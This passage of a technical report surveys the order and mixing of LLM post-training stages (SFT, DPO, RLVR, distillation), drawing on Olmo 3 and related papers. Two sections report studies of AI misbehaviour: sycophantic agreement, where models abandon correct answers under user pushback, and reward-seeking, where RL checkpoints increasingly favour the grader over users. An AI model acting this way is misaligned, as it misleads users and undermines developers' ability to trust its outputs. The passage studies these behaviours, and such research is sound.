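| BigBench-Hard (reasoning) | 84.1 | 83.7 | 83.2 | 86.8 |
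| ZebraLogic (puzzles) | 57.9 | 60.6 | 63.1 | 62.9 |
| IFEval (instructions) | 77.9 | 75.9 | 82.8 | 82.3 |

The DPO checkpoint led the SFT checkpoint by 2.6 points before reinforcement learning and by 2.2 afterwards. How much of the lead remained depended on the benchmark. On Omega, a mathematics test which the reinforcement learning data targeted directly, both starting points finished at about the same score. On AIME 2025, the gap shrank from 5.1 points to 1.8. On AlpacaEval, reinforcement learning did not improve scores, and the DPO model kept its lead. *Olmo 3* reports that the SFT start never ended ahead, but it did lead by less than a point on ZebraLogic and IFEval.

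These figures come from one run per starting point, and GPQA alone accounts for about a third of the final difference. The DPO model also received an extra stage of training, with up to 200,000 pairs written by outside models. Ai2 didn't give the SFT model extra reinforcement learning to match the compute used in that stage. Its 32B reasoning model was still improving after 2,300 steps, so a longer run might have narrowed the gap further.

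The DPO checkpoint was a better starting point for reinforcement learning than the SFT checkpoint, although its lower entropy might have suggested otherwise. Its pass@k on AIME was higher, even with 32 attempts, so pass@k was a better predictor than entropy here.

#### Choosing and stopping preference training

Ai2's experiments with Instruct, the version of Olmo 3 that answers without long reasoning, support the emphasis on contrast. Updating an older preference recipe with stronger models gave an average score of 55.4, no better than the old data's 55.5. Including answers from weak models and always rejecting the worst answer raised the average to 57.4. Pairs from one large and one small Qwen3 model gave 57.6, and combining the two sources gave 60.4.

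More pairs didn't always help. AlpacaEval and ZebraLogic scores stopped improving after roughly 75,000 to 100,000 pairs, while AIME 2024 scores were still rising when the others began to fall. Ai2 therefore treated dataset size as a setting to tune.

Models also learned to write longer answers from the pairs, because the preferred answers tended to be longer. In a fifth of the Qwen3 pairs, the difference in length was more than about 560 tokens. Ai2 limited the difference to 100 tokens in chat data, which lowered mathematics scores after DPO but produced a better model after reinforcement learning. *Olmo 3* suggests that shorter answers left the 7B model more room within its 8,000-token limit. As with SFT, the preference checkpoint with the best score wasn't the best starting point for the next stage.

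### Comparison or a better teacher?

In many early tests of AI preferences, a weaker model, often GPT-3.5, wrote the demonstrations, and a stronger one, often GPT-4, judged the pairs. This gave the comparison stage an advantage that came from the stronger model rather than from comparing. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (Sharma, Keh and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when the stronger model writes the demonstrations instead.

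One study compared training recipes on several base models, including Llama, Mistral and Yi, using the same set of prompts throughout. The usual two-stage recipe was SFT on GPT-3.5's answers to 10 percent of the prompts, then DPO on GPT-4's judgements for the other 90 percent. For most models, this did much better than SFT on GPT-3.5's answers to every prompt, sometimes by more than ten percentage points in win rate. But SFT on GPT-4's answers did as well as the two-stage recipe or better for every model. When GPT-4 supplied both the demonstrations and the judgements, the two-stage recipe had little or no advantage over SFT alone. Using Claude in the same roles gave similar results.

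Sharma and colleagues illustrate a possible reason with an artificial problem that has 100 possible actions. The teacher usually picks actions around the 80th percentile, and the student around the 40th. Copying 500,000 of the teacher's actions works better than learning from 500,000 comparisons of the student's own. This is another form of cold start, because the student almost never tries the best actions and the judge can therefore rarely rank them.

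The same model judged the training pairs and the final answers, which should have favoured training on its preferences and could also have favoured models that copied its style. The experiments used only one benchmark, AlpacaEval, and base models that are now old. Within those limits, they show that a gain after DPO doesn't prove that comparison caused it.

Later experiments removed the stronger judge. Geng and colleagues simply labelled the larger model's answer in each pair as preferred. This gave an average score of 63.4, about the same as the 62.9 they got with GPT-4o's judgements. In another test, DPO with preferred answers from a 3B model improved the student more than SFT on answers from a 72B model. In Olmo 3's experiment, Qwen3 32B wrote the answers for both SFT and DPO, and only DPO helped, so a better teacher can't explain the difference.

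Differences between the starting models may explain much of the disagreement. Sharma and colleagues began with base models that had not yet learned from a strong assistant. The models in the later tests had already had extensive SFT, including on data from strong models, and Olmo 3's had seen more than two million examples. This suggests imitating the best available teacher first and adding comparisons when more imitation stops helping. The different starting models don't fully reconcile the results, though. When GPT-4 filled both roles, Sharma and colleagues' pairs compared its answers with the student's, which should have provided the kind of gap that delta learning needs.

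Sharma and colleagues caution against applying their result to human feedback, because people often find judging answers easier than writing them. For a language model, judging two long answers can take more computation than writing one, so comparisons may lose the saving in effort that makes them attractive with people.

### Sycophancy from ordinary-looking pairs

A model shows sycophantic agreement when it gives up a correct answer because the user objects. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) traces this behaviour through the training stages of Olmo 3 7B Instruct. The study used 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model answered correctly at first. A user then objected in one of 11 ways, from "Are you sure?" to a demand that the model acknowledge its mistake.

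The SFT model switched to a wrong answer 12 percent of the time. The rate rose to 32 percent after DPO and stayed at about that level through RLVR. Blank and colleagues then retrained the SFT checkpoint in several ways to find the cause.

| Training after SFT | Sycophantic agreement |
|---|---|
| None | 12% |
| DPO on all the preference data | 32% |
| DPO on Qwen3 32B over Qwen3 0.6B | 35% |
| DPO on the same pairs with the labels reversed | 0.6% |
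| DPO on GPT-judged pairs only | Less than half of the full rise |
| SFT on the preferred answers | Less than half of the full rise |

The data contained no obvious examples of the behaviour. Only 4 percent of the pairs were multi-turn conversations, and a user corrected a fact in just 11 pairs. The preferred answers agreed with the user slightly less than the rejected ones did, according to a language model's assessment. When exactly one answer in a pair endorsed a false belief, that answer was preferred only about a tenth of the time.

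The trait seems to have come from the models that wrote the pairs. Qwen3 32B was 22.5 times as sycophantic as Qwen3 0.6B. When one model writes all the preferred answers and another all the rejected ones, DPO trains the student on whatever distinguishes the two models, including traits that no single pair makes visible. Blank and colleagues trained 15 students on pairs from different models and compared each student's rate with

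$$\ln\left(\frac{s_C}{s_R}\right)$$

where $s_C$ and $s_R$ are the sycophancy rates of the models that wrote the preferred and rejected answers. This log-ratio explained 76 percent of the variation between students. For the two Qwen3 models it is about 3.1, and for two equally sycophantic models it is zero.

Most of the experiments change either the data or the kind of feedback, which helps to separate their effects. Reversing the labels almost eliminated the behaviour, even though the method and the text stayed the same. Ai2's original DPO data for Tülu 3, with answers that GPT-4o selected from a large pool of models, slightly reduced sycophancy, while Qwen3 pairs more than doubled it in the same model. So DPO doesn't always make a model more sycophantic. But SFT on the same preferred answers had much less effect, and six other methods that learn from preferred and rejected answers raised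 sycophancy at least as much as DPO. The choice of models used to produce the answers determined the direction of the change, and contrastive training made the change larger, as it did with bold headings.

Filtering offers little protection. Removing the 60,000 pairs that seemed most responsible had only a weak effect, while 75,000 randomly chosen pairs produced the full rise in sycophancy. Blank and colleagues suggest choosing models with similar levels of sycophancy or drawing answers from a large pool. In Ai2's development tests, GPT-judged pairs from such a pool raised benchmark scores almost as much as the Qwen3 pairs did, so the safer data need not be much less useful. Giving up the combination of both sources would have lowered scores by about three points.

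The study covers models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and one kind of pressure from users. Its measure counts only changes from right answers to wrong ones. A model that never revised an answer would score zero, so the 0.6 percent after reversing the labels doesn't necessarily mean the model became better at judging when to revise.

### Where answers lose their variety

The loss of diversity has a different pattern. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) compared 13 Olmo 3 7B checkpoints on 15 tasks, including mathematics, code, summaries, stories and questions about contested values. For each prompt, they sampled 16 answers, converted them to vectors that represent meaning and measured the average distance between the vectors. They removed any written reasoning first, so the results describe only the final answers.

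The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity. Think is Olmo 3's reasoning version, and RL-Zero is trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model.

| Version | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | No such stage | No such stage | Only stage | 93% |

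Imitation caused most of the loss of variety in both versions that had all three stages. Comparison removed much more variety from Instruct than from Think, which had little left when DPO began. Karouzos and colleagues link Think's large early loss to its SFT data, in which two related teacher models wrote the answers.

SFT can also restore variety, and its effect depends heavily on the answers the model imitates. Ai2 started Instruct's SFT stage from Think's SFT checkpoint, which had already lost 62 percent of its variety. Training on answers from a wider range of sources reduced that loss to 38 percent.

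The evidence on DPO doesn't separate the effect of the method from the effect of the data. Think and Instruct had different amounts of variety before DPO, and their preference data also differed, since Instruct's included GPT-judged pairs and longer conversations. Karouzos and colleagues think the starting state matters more, but they studied released checkpoints and didn't swap the datasets. Training each SFT checkpoint on the other's preference pairs would test their explanation.

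Some of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers, which a developer would want to remove. To estimate how much, Karouzos and colleagues measured diversity again among correct answers only. Less than 10 percent of the loss remained on HumanEval, a programming test, but 57 to 64 percent remained on mathematics and 83 percent on IFEval, so correct answers had also become more alike on those tasks.

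This loss of variety reduces the benefit of asking a model the same question several times. Taking the most common of 16 answers raised the base model's accuracy on GSM8K problems by 24 points. Think gained only 0.4 points, largely because it was already right 93 percent of the time on the first attempt and its answers were nearly identical. Skipping SFT and DPO, as the RL-Zero versions did, preserved variety but left first-attempt accuracy at only 50 to 61 percent.

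The loss of diversity is harder to excuse where there is no single correct answer. Think lost 78 percent of the base model's diversity on PRISM, a set of conversations about values and contested subjects. In creative writing, Think and Instruct each lost about 63 percent, although a language model judge preferred their stories to the base model's more than 97 percent of the time. DPO trains a model toward the preferred story in each pair, and neither the preference label nor the DPO loss rewards variety across stories.

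### Learning what the grader wants

Reinforcement learning also risks teaching a model to seek high marks instead of doing what its users or developers want. Both aims produce the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards the right thing, so ordinary tests can't distinguish them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a post by researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, gives an older example from a video game. A program was rewarded for collecting a coin that always sat at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to run to the right.

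In the full study, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) separated the aims by changing what a model believed about its grader. They fine-tuned the model on invented documents in which the grader's wishes conflicted with those of users or developers, then counted how often it followed each. For the bridge summary, such documents might describe a grader that rewards summaries of fewer than ten words and readers who want to know why the bridge is closing. A model that left out the reason would be counted as following the grader.

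The researchers applied this test to checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3. The run aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Later checkpoints sided with the grader more often. Because all the checkpoints came from the same run, differences between base models can't explain the trend.

The result concerns reinforcement learning against a grader, so it may not apply to DPO on stored pairs, which uses no separate grader during training. Højmark and colleagues also didn't set out to compare graders trained on preferences with automatic checks, so the result doesn't show that comparisons cause the tendency. Running the same test on Olmo 3's public SFT, DPO and RLVR checkpoints would show whether the tendency first appears after DPO or only after reinforcement learning.

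## What happens if the stages are reversed, mixed or merged?

A later stage of training can undo part of what the model learned in an earlier one, which researchers call forgetting. Forgetting is the main argument against running imitation, comparison and reinforcement learning strictly one after another. A developer can instead change the order, alternate between two signals or merge them into a single stage. How well this works depends largely on how much the signals conflict and how long the last stage runs.

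### Returning to imitation after preferences

Developers sometimes train an assistant on preferences and later fine-tune it on demonstrations for a new task. Fernando, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Supervised Fine-Tuning and Preference Learning*, proved that DPO followed by SFT can leave a model short of the best compromise between the two, however long both stages run. They judge a compromise by a weighted average of the losses,

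$$\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) + (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta)$$

where $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how much the preferences count. For some datasets, the weighted loss after sequential training stays above its lowest possible value by an amount that doesn't shrink with more steps.

The theorem establishes only that such datasets exist. For the proof, Fernando and colleagues constructed one with a single preference pair, a single demonstration and a model with one adjustable parameter. Their two losses simplify to

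$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \log\big(1+e^{\theta/2+5}\big) \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = \log\big(1+e^{-\theta/2}\big)$$

DPO lowers $\theta$ and SFT raises it. When the two losses are weighted equally, the best compromise is $\theta=-5$. But after the same large number of steps on each, $\theta$ ends at zero or above, where the weighted loss is more than 0.25 higher than at $\theta=-5$. Longer training doesn't help, because SFT keeps raising $\theta$ for as long as it runs.

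In this example, the length of the second stage causes as much of the trouble as the order does. DPO takes $\theta$ far below −5, so SFT passes through the best compromise as it raises $\theta$ again. A developer who stopped SFT there would lose almost nothing. A real model also has billions of parameters, so it may be able to fit both datasets without such a direct conflict.

Fernando and colleagues propose two ways to alternate between the losses within one stage:

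- **ALRIGHT** picks a loss at random for each update, choosing DPO with probability $\lambda$ and SFT otherwise. For a simplified model in which both losses are convex, they proved that the gap to the best compromise shrinks towards zero, roughly as $\log T/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ steps.
- **MAXRIGHT** compares how far each loss is from the best value it could reach alone, weights the two gaps by $\lambda$ and $1-\lambda$, and trains on whichever is larger. This requires an estimate of both best values in advance.

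They tested both on Llama 3 8B, using LoRA to train it on a public set of human preferences and on demonstrations by GPT-4. The table shows how often GPT-4 Turbo picked a model's answers over reference answers from the preference dataset.

| Method | Mostly SFT | Even split | Mostly DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| One stage after the other | 57% | 66% | 59% |
| Both losses at every step | 82% | 84% | 88% |
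| ALRIGHT | 88% | 86% | 87% |
| MAXRIGHT | 87% | 86% | 84% |

Alternating between the two losses did about as well as computing both at every step, but computing both took up to 58 percent longer than sequential training. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the differences were small and inconsistent. Sequential models scored about 73 percent, and alternating models scored between 72 and 76 percent.

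The win rates are the strongest practical evidence here for mixing imitation with comparison, but they come from one pair of datasets. The theorem covers DPO followed by SFT, the reverse of the usual order. Fernando and colleagues first fine-tuned a reference model on the preferred answers, so even this order began with some imitation. In tests on the smaller Pythia 1B model, the final SFT stage had more influence than DPO even when DPO had run five times as long.

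### A higher loss without lost ability

In *On the Non-decoupling of Supervised Fine-tuning and Reinforcement Learning in Post-training*, Niu, Bai and colleagues (2026) argue more generally that the second stage will damage the result of the first, whether SFT or reinforcement learning comes first.

Their first theorem covers the usual order. Suppose that SFT has matched the demonstrations perfectly, so the model gives each answer exactly as often as the demonstrations do. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty then multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and divides by $Z(x)$, as in the exact solution for comparisons. Taking logarithms and averaging over the demonstrations gives the change in the SFT loss:

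$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\pi_{\text{RL}}) - \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\pi_{\text{SFT}}) = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\log Z(x) - \tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[r(x,y)\big]\Big] \;\ge\; 0$$

The change can't be negative, because the average of an exponential is at least the exponential of the average. It is zero only if, for each prompt, every answer the model gives earns the same reward.

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, each with a probability of 0.5. The first earns a reward of 1, the second earns 0, and $\beta=1$. Reinforcement learning gives them weights of $0.5e \approx 1.359$ and 0.5, which add up to $Z \approx 1.859$. The new probabilities are therefore 0.73 and 0.27. The demonstrations still contain the two answers equally often, so the SFT loss rises from $\log 2 \approx 0.693$ to

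$$-\tfrac12\log 0.731 - \tfrac12\log 0.269 \approx 0.813$$

The calculation is correct, but it doesn't show that the model has lost an ability. A perfect fit has the lowest possible SFT loss, so any change in the probabilities raises that loss. The increase is exactly the KL divergence between the demonstrations and the new model. If the rewards were swapped, the second answer would become more likely and the loss would rise by the same amount.

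If half the demonstrations for the bridge summary say March and half say May, a model that imitates them perfectly gets the date wrong half the time. Rewarding the correct month makes the model right 73 percent of the time with $\beta=1$ and more than 99.99 percent of the time with $\beta=0.1$. With $\beta=0.1$, the SFT loss rises to 5.0 even though the model is almost always right.

Niu and colleagues' second theorem concludes that SFT after reinforcement learning lowers the reward. It assumes that, near the model that reinforcement learning produced, any change lowers the reward at least in proportion to its KL divergence. This is a strong assumption, and the theorem follows from it almost immediately. But a model trained with a KL penalty usually hasn't reached the highest possible reward. In the example with two answers, the model's average reward is 0.73, and SFT on demonstrations of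 the first answer alone would raise it towards 1. A weaker result in the same paper allows the reward to rise after a small amount of SFT.

They also tested both orders on Qwen3-0.6B, which had to judge whether English sentences were grammatical. When reinforcement learning came second, the SFT loss rose above the untrained model's, but the paper reports no accompanying drop in accuracy. When SFT came second, accuracy fell sharply and ended at 67.2 percent, below the untrained model's 69.5 percent. SFT on labelled examples of the task should have helped, though, so the problem may be how this SFT stage was set up.

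Developers should test the skill itself after each stage to detect forgetting, because a higher loss on the old demonstrations shows only that the model's answers have changed.

### Preferences that clash and preferences that agree

*Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (Bhandari, Fay and colleagues, 2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with DPO on one objective and then another, in both orders, for four pairs of objectives. Both stages used comparisons, and only the preferences changed.

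Bhandari and colleagues scored each objective on held-out pairs of answers. The score is the share of pairs for which training made the model favour the preferred answer more than it originally did, so 50 percent means no overall change.

| First objective, then second | First objective after stage 1 | First objective after stage 2 | Second objective after stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless, then helpful (HH-RLHF) | 67.0% | 61.4% | 57.8% |
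| Helpful, then harmless (HH-RLHF) | 66.1% | 55.4% | 59.7% |
| Verbosity, then coherence | 86.1% | 80.1% | 59.8% |
| Coherence, then verbosity | 66.0% | 57.0% | 83.9% |
| Harmless, then helpful (PKU-SafeRLHF) | 95.6% | 95.9% | 58.7% |
| Helpful, then harmless (PKU-SafeRLHF) | 67.3% | 57.4% | 95.4% |
| Instruction following, then honesty | 85.1% | 87.8% | 86.0% |
| Honesty, then instruction following | 82.4% | 84.1% | 87.9% |

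The second stage partly erased the gains from the first in five of the eight runs. Instruction following and honesty improved each other in both orders, probably because the dataset rewards similar answers for both. In PKU-SafeRLHF, harmlessness had a very strong training signal and survived later training on helpfulness, but helpfulness didn't survive later training on harmlessness as well.

On both safety datasets, training on harmlessness first produced higher scores on both objectives. The margins were only about two points on HH-RLHF and at most 1.3 points on PKU-SafeRLHF, and each order was run only once, so the results don't establish a rule. With verbosity and coherence, each objective finished about three or four points higher when it was trained second, so neither order was better for both.

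Before committing to an order, a developer could train a model on each objective alone and measure its performance on the other, which gives some warning of conflict. After training on harmlessness alone, the HH-RLHF model scored 38.1 percent on helpfulness, well below the neutral 50. The model trained on instruction following alone already scored 84.3 percent on honesty.

Averages also hide changes in individual pairs. When the model was trained on harmlessness after helpfulness on HH-RLHF, the helpfulness pairs it had previously ranked most confidently had the largest losses. In the runs on honesty and instruction following, the pairs ranked most confidently gained the most.

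In every run by Bhandari and colleagues, forgetting occurred even though the gradients of the two objectives were almost at right angles, with cosines between −0.007 and 0.028. In Fernando and colleagues' one-parameter example, the updates directly oppose the earlier objective. Bhandari and colleagues suggest that the model drifts when it no longer sees the earlier data, or that one signal is much stronger than the other. They measured gradients at only a few steps and only in the LoRA matrices, so the cause remains uncertain.

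### Distillation before or after reinforcement learning

The most detailed experiments on changing the order concern on-policy distillation. In *Understanding the Synergy Between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training*, Acikgoz, Li and colleagues (2026) used Qwen3-4B-Base as the student and the finished Qwen3-14B as the teacher. They averaged scores across six mathematics benchmarks and GPQA-Diamond, a science test. The student started at 18.9 percent, and the teacher scored 42.1 percent.

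They first prepared the student in different ways, then distilled from the same teacher for 200 steps:

| Preparation | Before distillation | After distillation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.9% | 29.2% |
| SFT, 25 steps | 30.7% | 29.2% |
| SFT, 75 steps | 31.3% | 34.7% |
| SFT, 150 steps | 33.4% | 35.3% |
| SFT, 348 steps | 33.9% | 34.5% |
| RLVR | 38.5% | 28.4% |

A short SFT stage on the teacher's correct solutions helped, but its benefit levelled off after about 75 to 150 steps. The loss on held-out solutions first flattened at about step 100, so that would have been a reasonable place to stop. NVIDIA's light SFT warmup for Nemotron 3 Ultra had much the same purpose.

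Most of the improvement in the warmed-up students came from SFT itself. After 150 steps of SFT, distillation added only two points. The gap between these students and the one with no preparation may also partly reflect answer length, since the paper lists a limit of 4,096 tokens for its standard distillation runs and 8,192 for the warmed-up ones.

The RLVR student was the strongest before distillation and the weakest afterwards. It lost ten points although its token probabilities moved closer to the teacher's. The distillation signal at each token depends only on the two models' probabilities, not on whether the final answer is right. If RLVR taught the student a successful approach that the teacher rarely uses, distillation can make that approach less likely. Xiaomi's default version of distillation adds a reward for the outcome, which might protect such approaches, but Acikgoz and colleagues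 did not use that reward.

The teacher was also only 3.6 points better than the RLVR student, so the student had little to learn from it on average. Recipes that end in distillation usually use specialist teachers that reinforcement learning has made stronger than the student in their own domains, so this result doesn't show that distillation should never follow RLVR. Strong students also don't always collapse. Qwen's own finished 4B model started at 39.6 percent and lost at most 1.9 points with any of three teachers.

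#### When to stop distilling

Long distillation also hurt students that had no RLVR training. One reached 33.6 percent before falling to 29.2. Across nine runs with three teachers, the average score was 33.1 percent after 40 steps, 27.9 after 100 and 30.4 after 200. Agreement with the teacher stayed high while accuracy fell, so it was a poor guide to when to stop.

A larger teacher didn't prevent this. After 200 steps, the 4B student scored 32.7 percent with an 8B teacher but only 29.3 percent with a 32B one. Acikgoz and colleagues measured the share of the student's tokens to which the teacher gave a higher probability than the student did. At the start, it was 55 percent for the 8B teacher and 33 percent for the 32B teacher, so training with the larger teacher mostly discouraged what the student wrote. The measure is promising, but the smallest teacher always scored highest on it in this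 comparison, so a developer could have made the same choice by size alone.

#### Which start is better for RLVR?

Acikgoz and colleagues then put reinforcement learning last. They prepared one set of students with SFT and another with distillation, using the same teacher and problems, and gave both the same RLVR training. Before RLVR, the two sets had similar scores, with the SFT students slightly ahead on average.

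After 260 steps of RLVR, the students first trained with distillation scored between 38.5 and 43.1 percent and were still improving. Those first trained with SFT scored between 33.4 and 36.8 percent and had made most of their progress in the first 100 steps. The best student had switched to RLVR after 50 steps of distillation, when its score in that stage was highest. Students that switched later finished between 38.5 and 40.8 percent.

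Differences in entropy don't explain distillation's advantage over SFT. Some SFT students started RLVR with more varied token choices than the distilled students and still finished lower. Acikgoz and colleagues suggest that distillation helps because the teacher comments on the student's own answers, which are also the answers RLVR has to improve.

Distillation also finished ahead of SFT with Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. But those distilled students already scored higher than their SFT counterparts before RLVR began, so their results are weaker evidence that distillation made later learning easier. The runs tested several switch points but didn't repeat each one with different random seeds.

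The SFT stage in this comparison was also light, with at most 250 steps, one solution per problem and a learning rate ten times lower than in the warm-up experiments. Ding and colleagues' case for long SFT rests on far more data, so the results don't conflict directly. This SFT stage also looks weak because the student that received RLVR without any preparation, on a different set of problems, reached 38.5 percent, higher than every student that began with SFT.

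#### Improving the teacher first

The largest gain came from applying RLVR to the teacher before distillation. This raised the teacher's score from 42.1 to about 57 percent, and a student distilled from it scored 42.2 instead of 29.2. Adding a brief SFT warm-up brought the student to 43.8. As a control, Acikgoz and colleagues fine-tuned the teacher on its own correct solutions. This hardly changed its score, and the students it taught did no better than before.

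They also alternated SFT and distillation over four rounds with the 1.7B student. Its score on four mathematics tests fell from 19.5 to 16.6 percent when the teacher stayed the same, but ended at 21.4 percent when each round used a later RLVR checkpoint of the teacher. Even the best alternating run finished 0.9 points below a single distillation stage on the full set of tests. The alternating students' answers tended to reach the length limit, so this small experiment can't settle whether repeated rounds are useful.

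### Merging imitation and reinforcement learning

Merged methods avoid switching stages by using demonstrations and rewards in the same update. *Learning to Reason under Off-Policy Guidance* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents the best known of these, LUFFY, which is designed for models that rarely solve a problem on their own.

Ordinary GRPO might sample eight answers from the model. LUFFY samples seven and adds one correct solution by DeepSeek-R1. It then gives each answer an advantage equal to its reward minus the group's average, without dividing by the standard deviation. The result depends on how well the model is doing:

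| Model's own right answers | Advantage of R1's solution | Advantage of a right answer by the model | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 7 | 0.875 | None present | −0.125 |
| 4 of 7 | 0.375 | 0.375 | −0.625 |
| 7 of 7 | 0 | 0 | None present |

When the model fails every time, nearly all the positive signal comes from imitating the demonstration. As the model improves, more of that signal comes from its own correct answers, and the demonstration has no effect once every answer is right. In ordinary GRPO, a model learns nothing from a group of answers that all fail, but here the demonstration gives it a correct solution to learn from.

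#### Learning unfamiliar steps

Mixing the answers in this way created a new problem, because the student learned little from steps it didn't already know. To correct for the demonstration coming from another model, the algorithm weights each token according to how likely the student was to write it. As *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains, LUFFY treats all the teacher's probabilities as 1 instead of computing them, so the weight is the student's own probability, $\pi$. A token with a probability of 0.01 therefore gets a fiftieth of the weight of one at 0.5.

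Yan and colleagues replace $\pi$ in the objective with $\pi/(\pi+0.1)$. After differentiation, the weight on a token's log-probability gradient becomes

$$\frac{0.1\,\pi}{(\pi+0.1)^2}$$

This weight is about 0.083 for a token with probability 0.01 and 0.139 for one with probability 0.5, so the unlikely token now has more than half the weight of the likely one. Ordinary SFT weights every token equally, so LUFFY teaches unfamiliar steps less strongly than SFT but more strongly than the uncorrected mixture. Without this change to the weights, the model improved quickly at first but eventually did no better than with ordinary reinforcement learning.

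#### How well merging works

Yan and colleagues compared five ways of training Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The first column of scores averages six mathematics benchmarks, and the second averages three tests of science and general knowledge.

| Training | Mathematics | Other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 44.1 | 47.5 |
| RLVR | 45.5 | 57.3 |
| RLVR with the SFT loss added | 40.1 | 46.0 |
| SFT, then RLVR | 48.2 | 44.8 |
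| LUFFY | 50.1 | 57.8 |

Adding the two losses gave the worst mathematics score, so how a method combines the signals matters. LUFFY beat SFT followed by RLVR by 1.9 points in mathematics and 13 points in other subjects, with 59 percent as much GPU time. Most of its advantage in other subjects came from avoiding the damage SFT did, since RLVR alone scored almost as well there.

LUFFY most clearly helped a weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B. On a set of hard problems, the model's rewards collapsed to zero under ordinary RLVR but rose steadily with LUFFY. The collapse is a cold-start problem, which developers usually try to solve with a separate SFT stage.

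Ding and colleagues got the opposite result: SFT followed by reinforcement learning outperformed LUFFY. However, they had far more demonstrations than Yan and colleagues, whose dataset had about 45,000 problems with one solution each. A separate SFT stage may therefore make better use of a large collection of demonstrations, while merging the stages may be more useful when the collection is small or the model needs to keep its other skills.

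#### Choosing the mixture during training

Two other merged methods adjust the balance between SFT and reinforcement learning according to the model's current state. Hybrid Post-Training (HPT), from *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), chooses between them for each question. The model answers the question several times. If enough answers are right, it learns from them by reinforcement learning. Otherwise, it learns from a demonstration by SFT. A batch can therefore contain both kinds of training, and a question can move from one to the other as the model improves. In the paper's experiments on Qwen and Llama models, HPT beat both LUFFY and SFT followed by reinforcement learning.

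SRFT, short for supervised reinforcement fine-tuning, applies the supervised and reinforcement learning losses together and adjusts their weights using the model's entropy. When the model is very uncertain, SRFT reduces the weight on demonstrations so that they don't push the model too abruptly towards another model's style. Fu and colleagues introduced the method in *SRFT* (2025) and reported an average of 59.1 percent on five mathematics benchmarks, nine points above the best reinforcement learning methods that used no demonstrations.

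Both methods replace a single switch point with many small decisions, but a developer still has to choose a threshold or a weighting rule. All three merged methods combine imitation with RLVR, which relies on answers that a program can check, so their results don't show whether demonstrations and human preferences would merge equally well.

### Moving preferences into pretraining

Training can also introduce preferences much earlier, during pretraining. In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (2023), Korbak and colleagues asked whether a model should learn from undesirable text first and unlearn it later, or learn from the start which text is undesirable. They compared five pretraining objectives on small models, aiming for less offensive text, fewer leaks of personal information, and Python code that followed a style guide.

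The best method overall was conditional training. An automatic scorer rates each piece of text, and the developer inserts a "good" or "bad" marker before it. The model then trains on ordinary next-token prediction, so in effect it learns a preference through imitation. It still learns facts and language from the bad text, but it associates that text with the "bad" marker. When using the model, the developer starts the prompt with the "good" marker.

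Conditional training reduced undesirable text by up to tenfold and largely preserved performance on other tasks. Korbak and colleagues also pretrained some models normally and introduced the feedback only for the last half or the last tenth of training. These models produced more undesirable text than models given the feedback throughout.

This is some of the most direct evidence that training on preferences can work better when it starts before ordinary imitation has finished. But the models had only 124 million parameters, and classifiers and simple rules stood in for human judgements. Scoring an entire pretraining corpus is also a bigger commitment than adding a preference stage, because a developer who later changes the scoring standard may have to pretrain again.

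In *Safety Pretraining* (2025), Maini and colleagues extended the idea to models with 1.7 billion parameters. They filtered harmful web text, rewrote some of it in a safer context, added examples of refusals and tagged the remaining harmful passages. Together, these steps reduced the success rate of harmful requests from 38.8 to 8.4 percent without lowering scores on general tasks. Much of the improvement may come from better examples to imitate, rather than from the tags that encode the preference. Bansal and colleagues also introduced a later-stage signal sooner, with early RLVR, but they left the pretraining objective unchanged.

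## When is a model's critique reliable enough to train on?

Developers usually get demonstrations and comparisons from a source they have reason to trust, such as a labeler, a stronger model or a test suite, but a critique often comes from the same model that needs correcting. Before switching to critique, a developer has to find out whether the critiques are correct and whether they contain information the model doesn't already use when it answers.

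In the bridge example, a critique can meet both conditions because the model can check the summary against the article. Comparing "May" with the date in the article is easier than writing a good summary, so a model may catch a mistake it has just made. Without the article, the model would have only the memory that produced "May", and a second look could just as easily change a right date to a wrong one.

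### The founding study

Saunders and colleagues trained critics for summaries that cover one aspect of a text, such as the setting of a story. They collected more than 6,000 questions with summaries, based on over 2,000 stories, Wikipedia articles and web pages. One model learned six tasks together:

| Task | What the model receives | What it writes |
|---|---|---|
| Answering | Question | Summary |
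| Flaw detection | Question, summary | Whether the summary has a flaw |
| Critique | Question, summary | A description of one flaw |
| Judging critiques | Question, summary, critique | Whether the critique is valid and helpful |
| Conditional refinement | Question, summary, critique | A better summary |
| Direct refinement | Question, summary | A better summary, without seeing a critique |

The data came in three rounds. Labelers first wrote summaries, and a model learned to imitate them. Labelers then marked flaws in that model's summaries, wrote critiques and made corrections. After training on this material too, the model wrote its own critiques, and labelers judged whether they were helpful. The rounds came in this order because labelers couldn't critique the model's summaries before it had written any. Every round used supervised fine-tuning, and the study didn't compare different times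 to switch from one round to the next.

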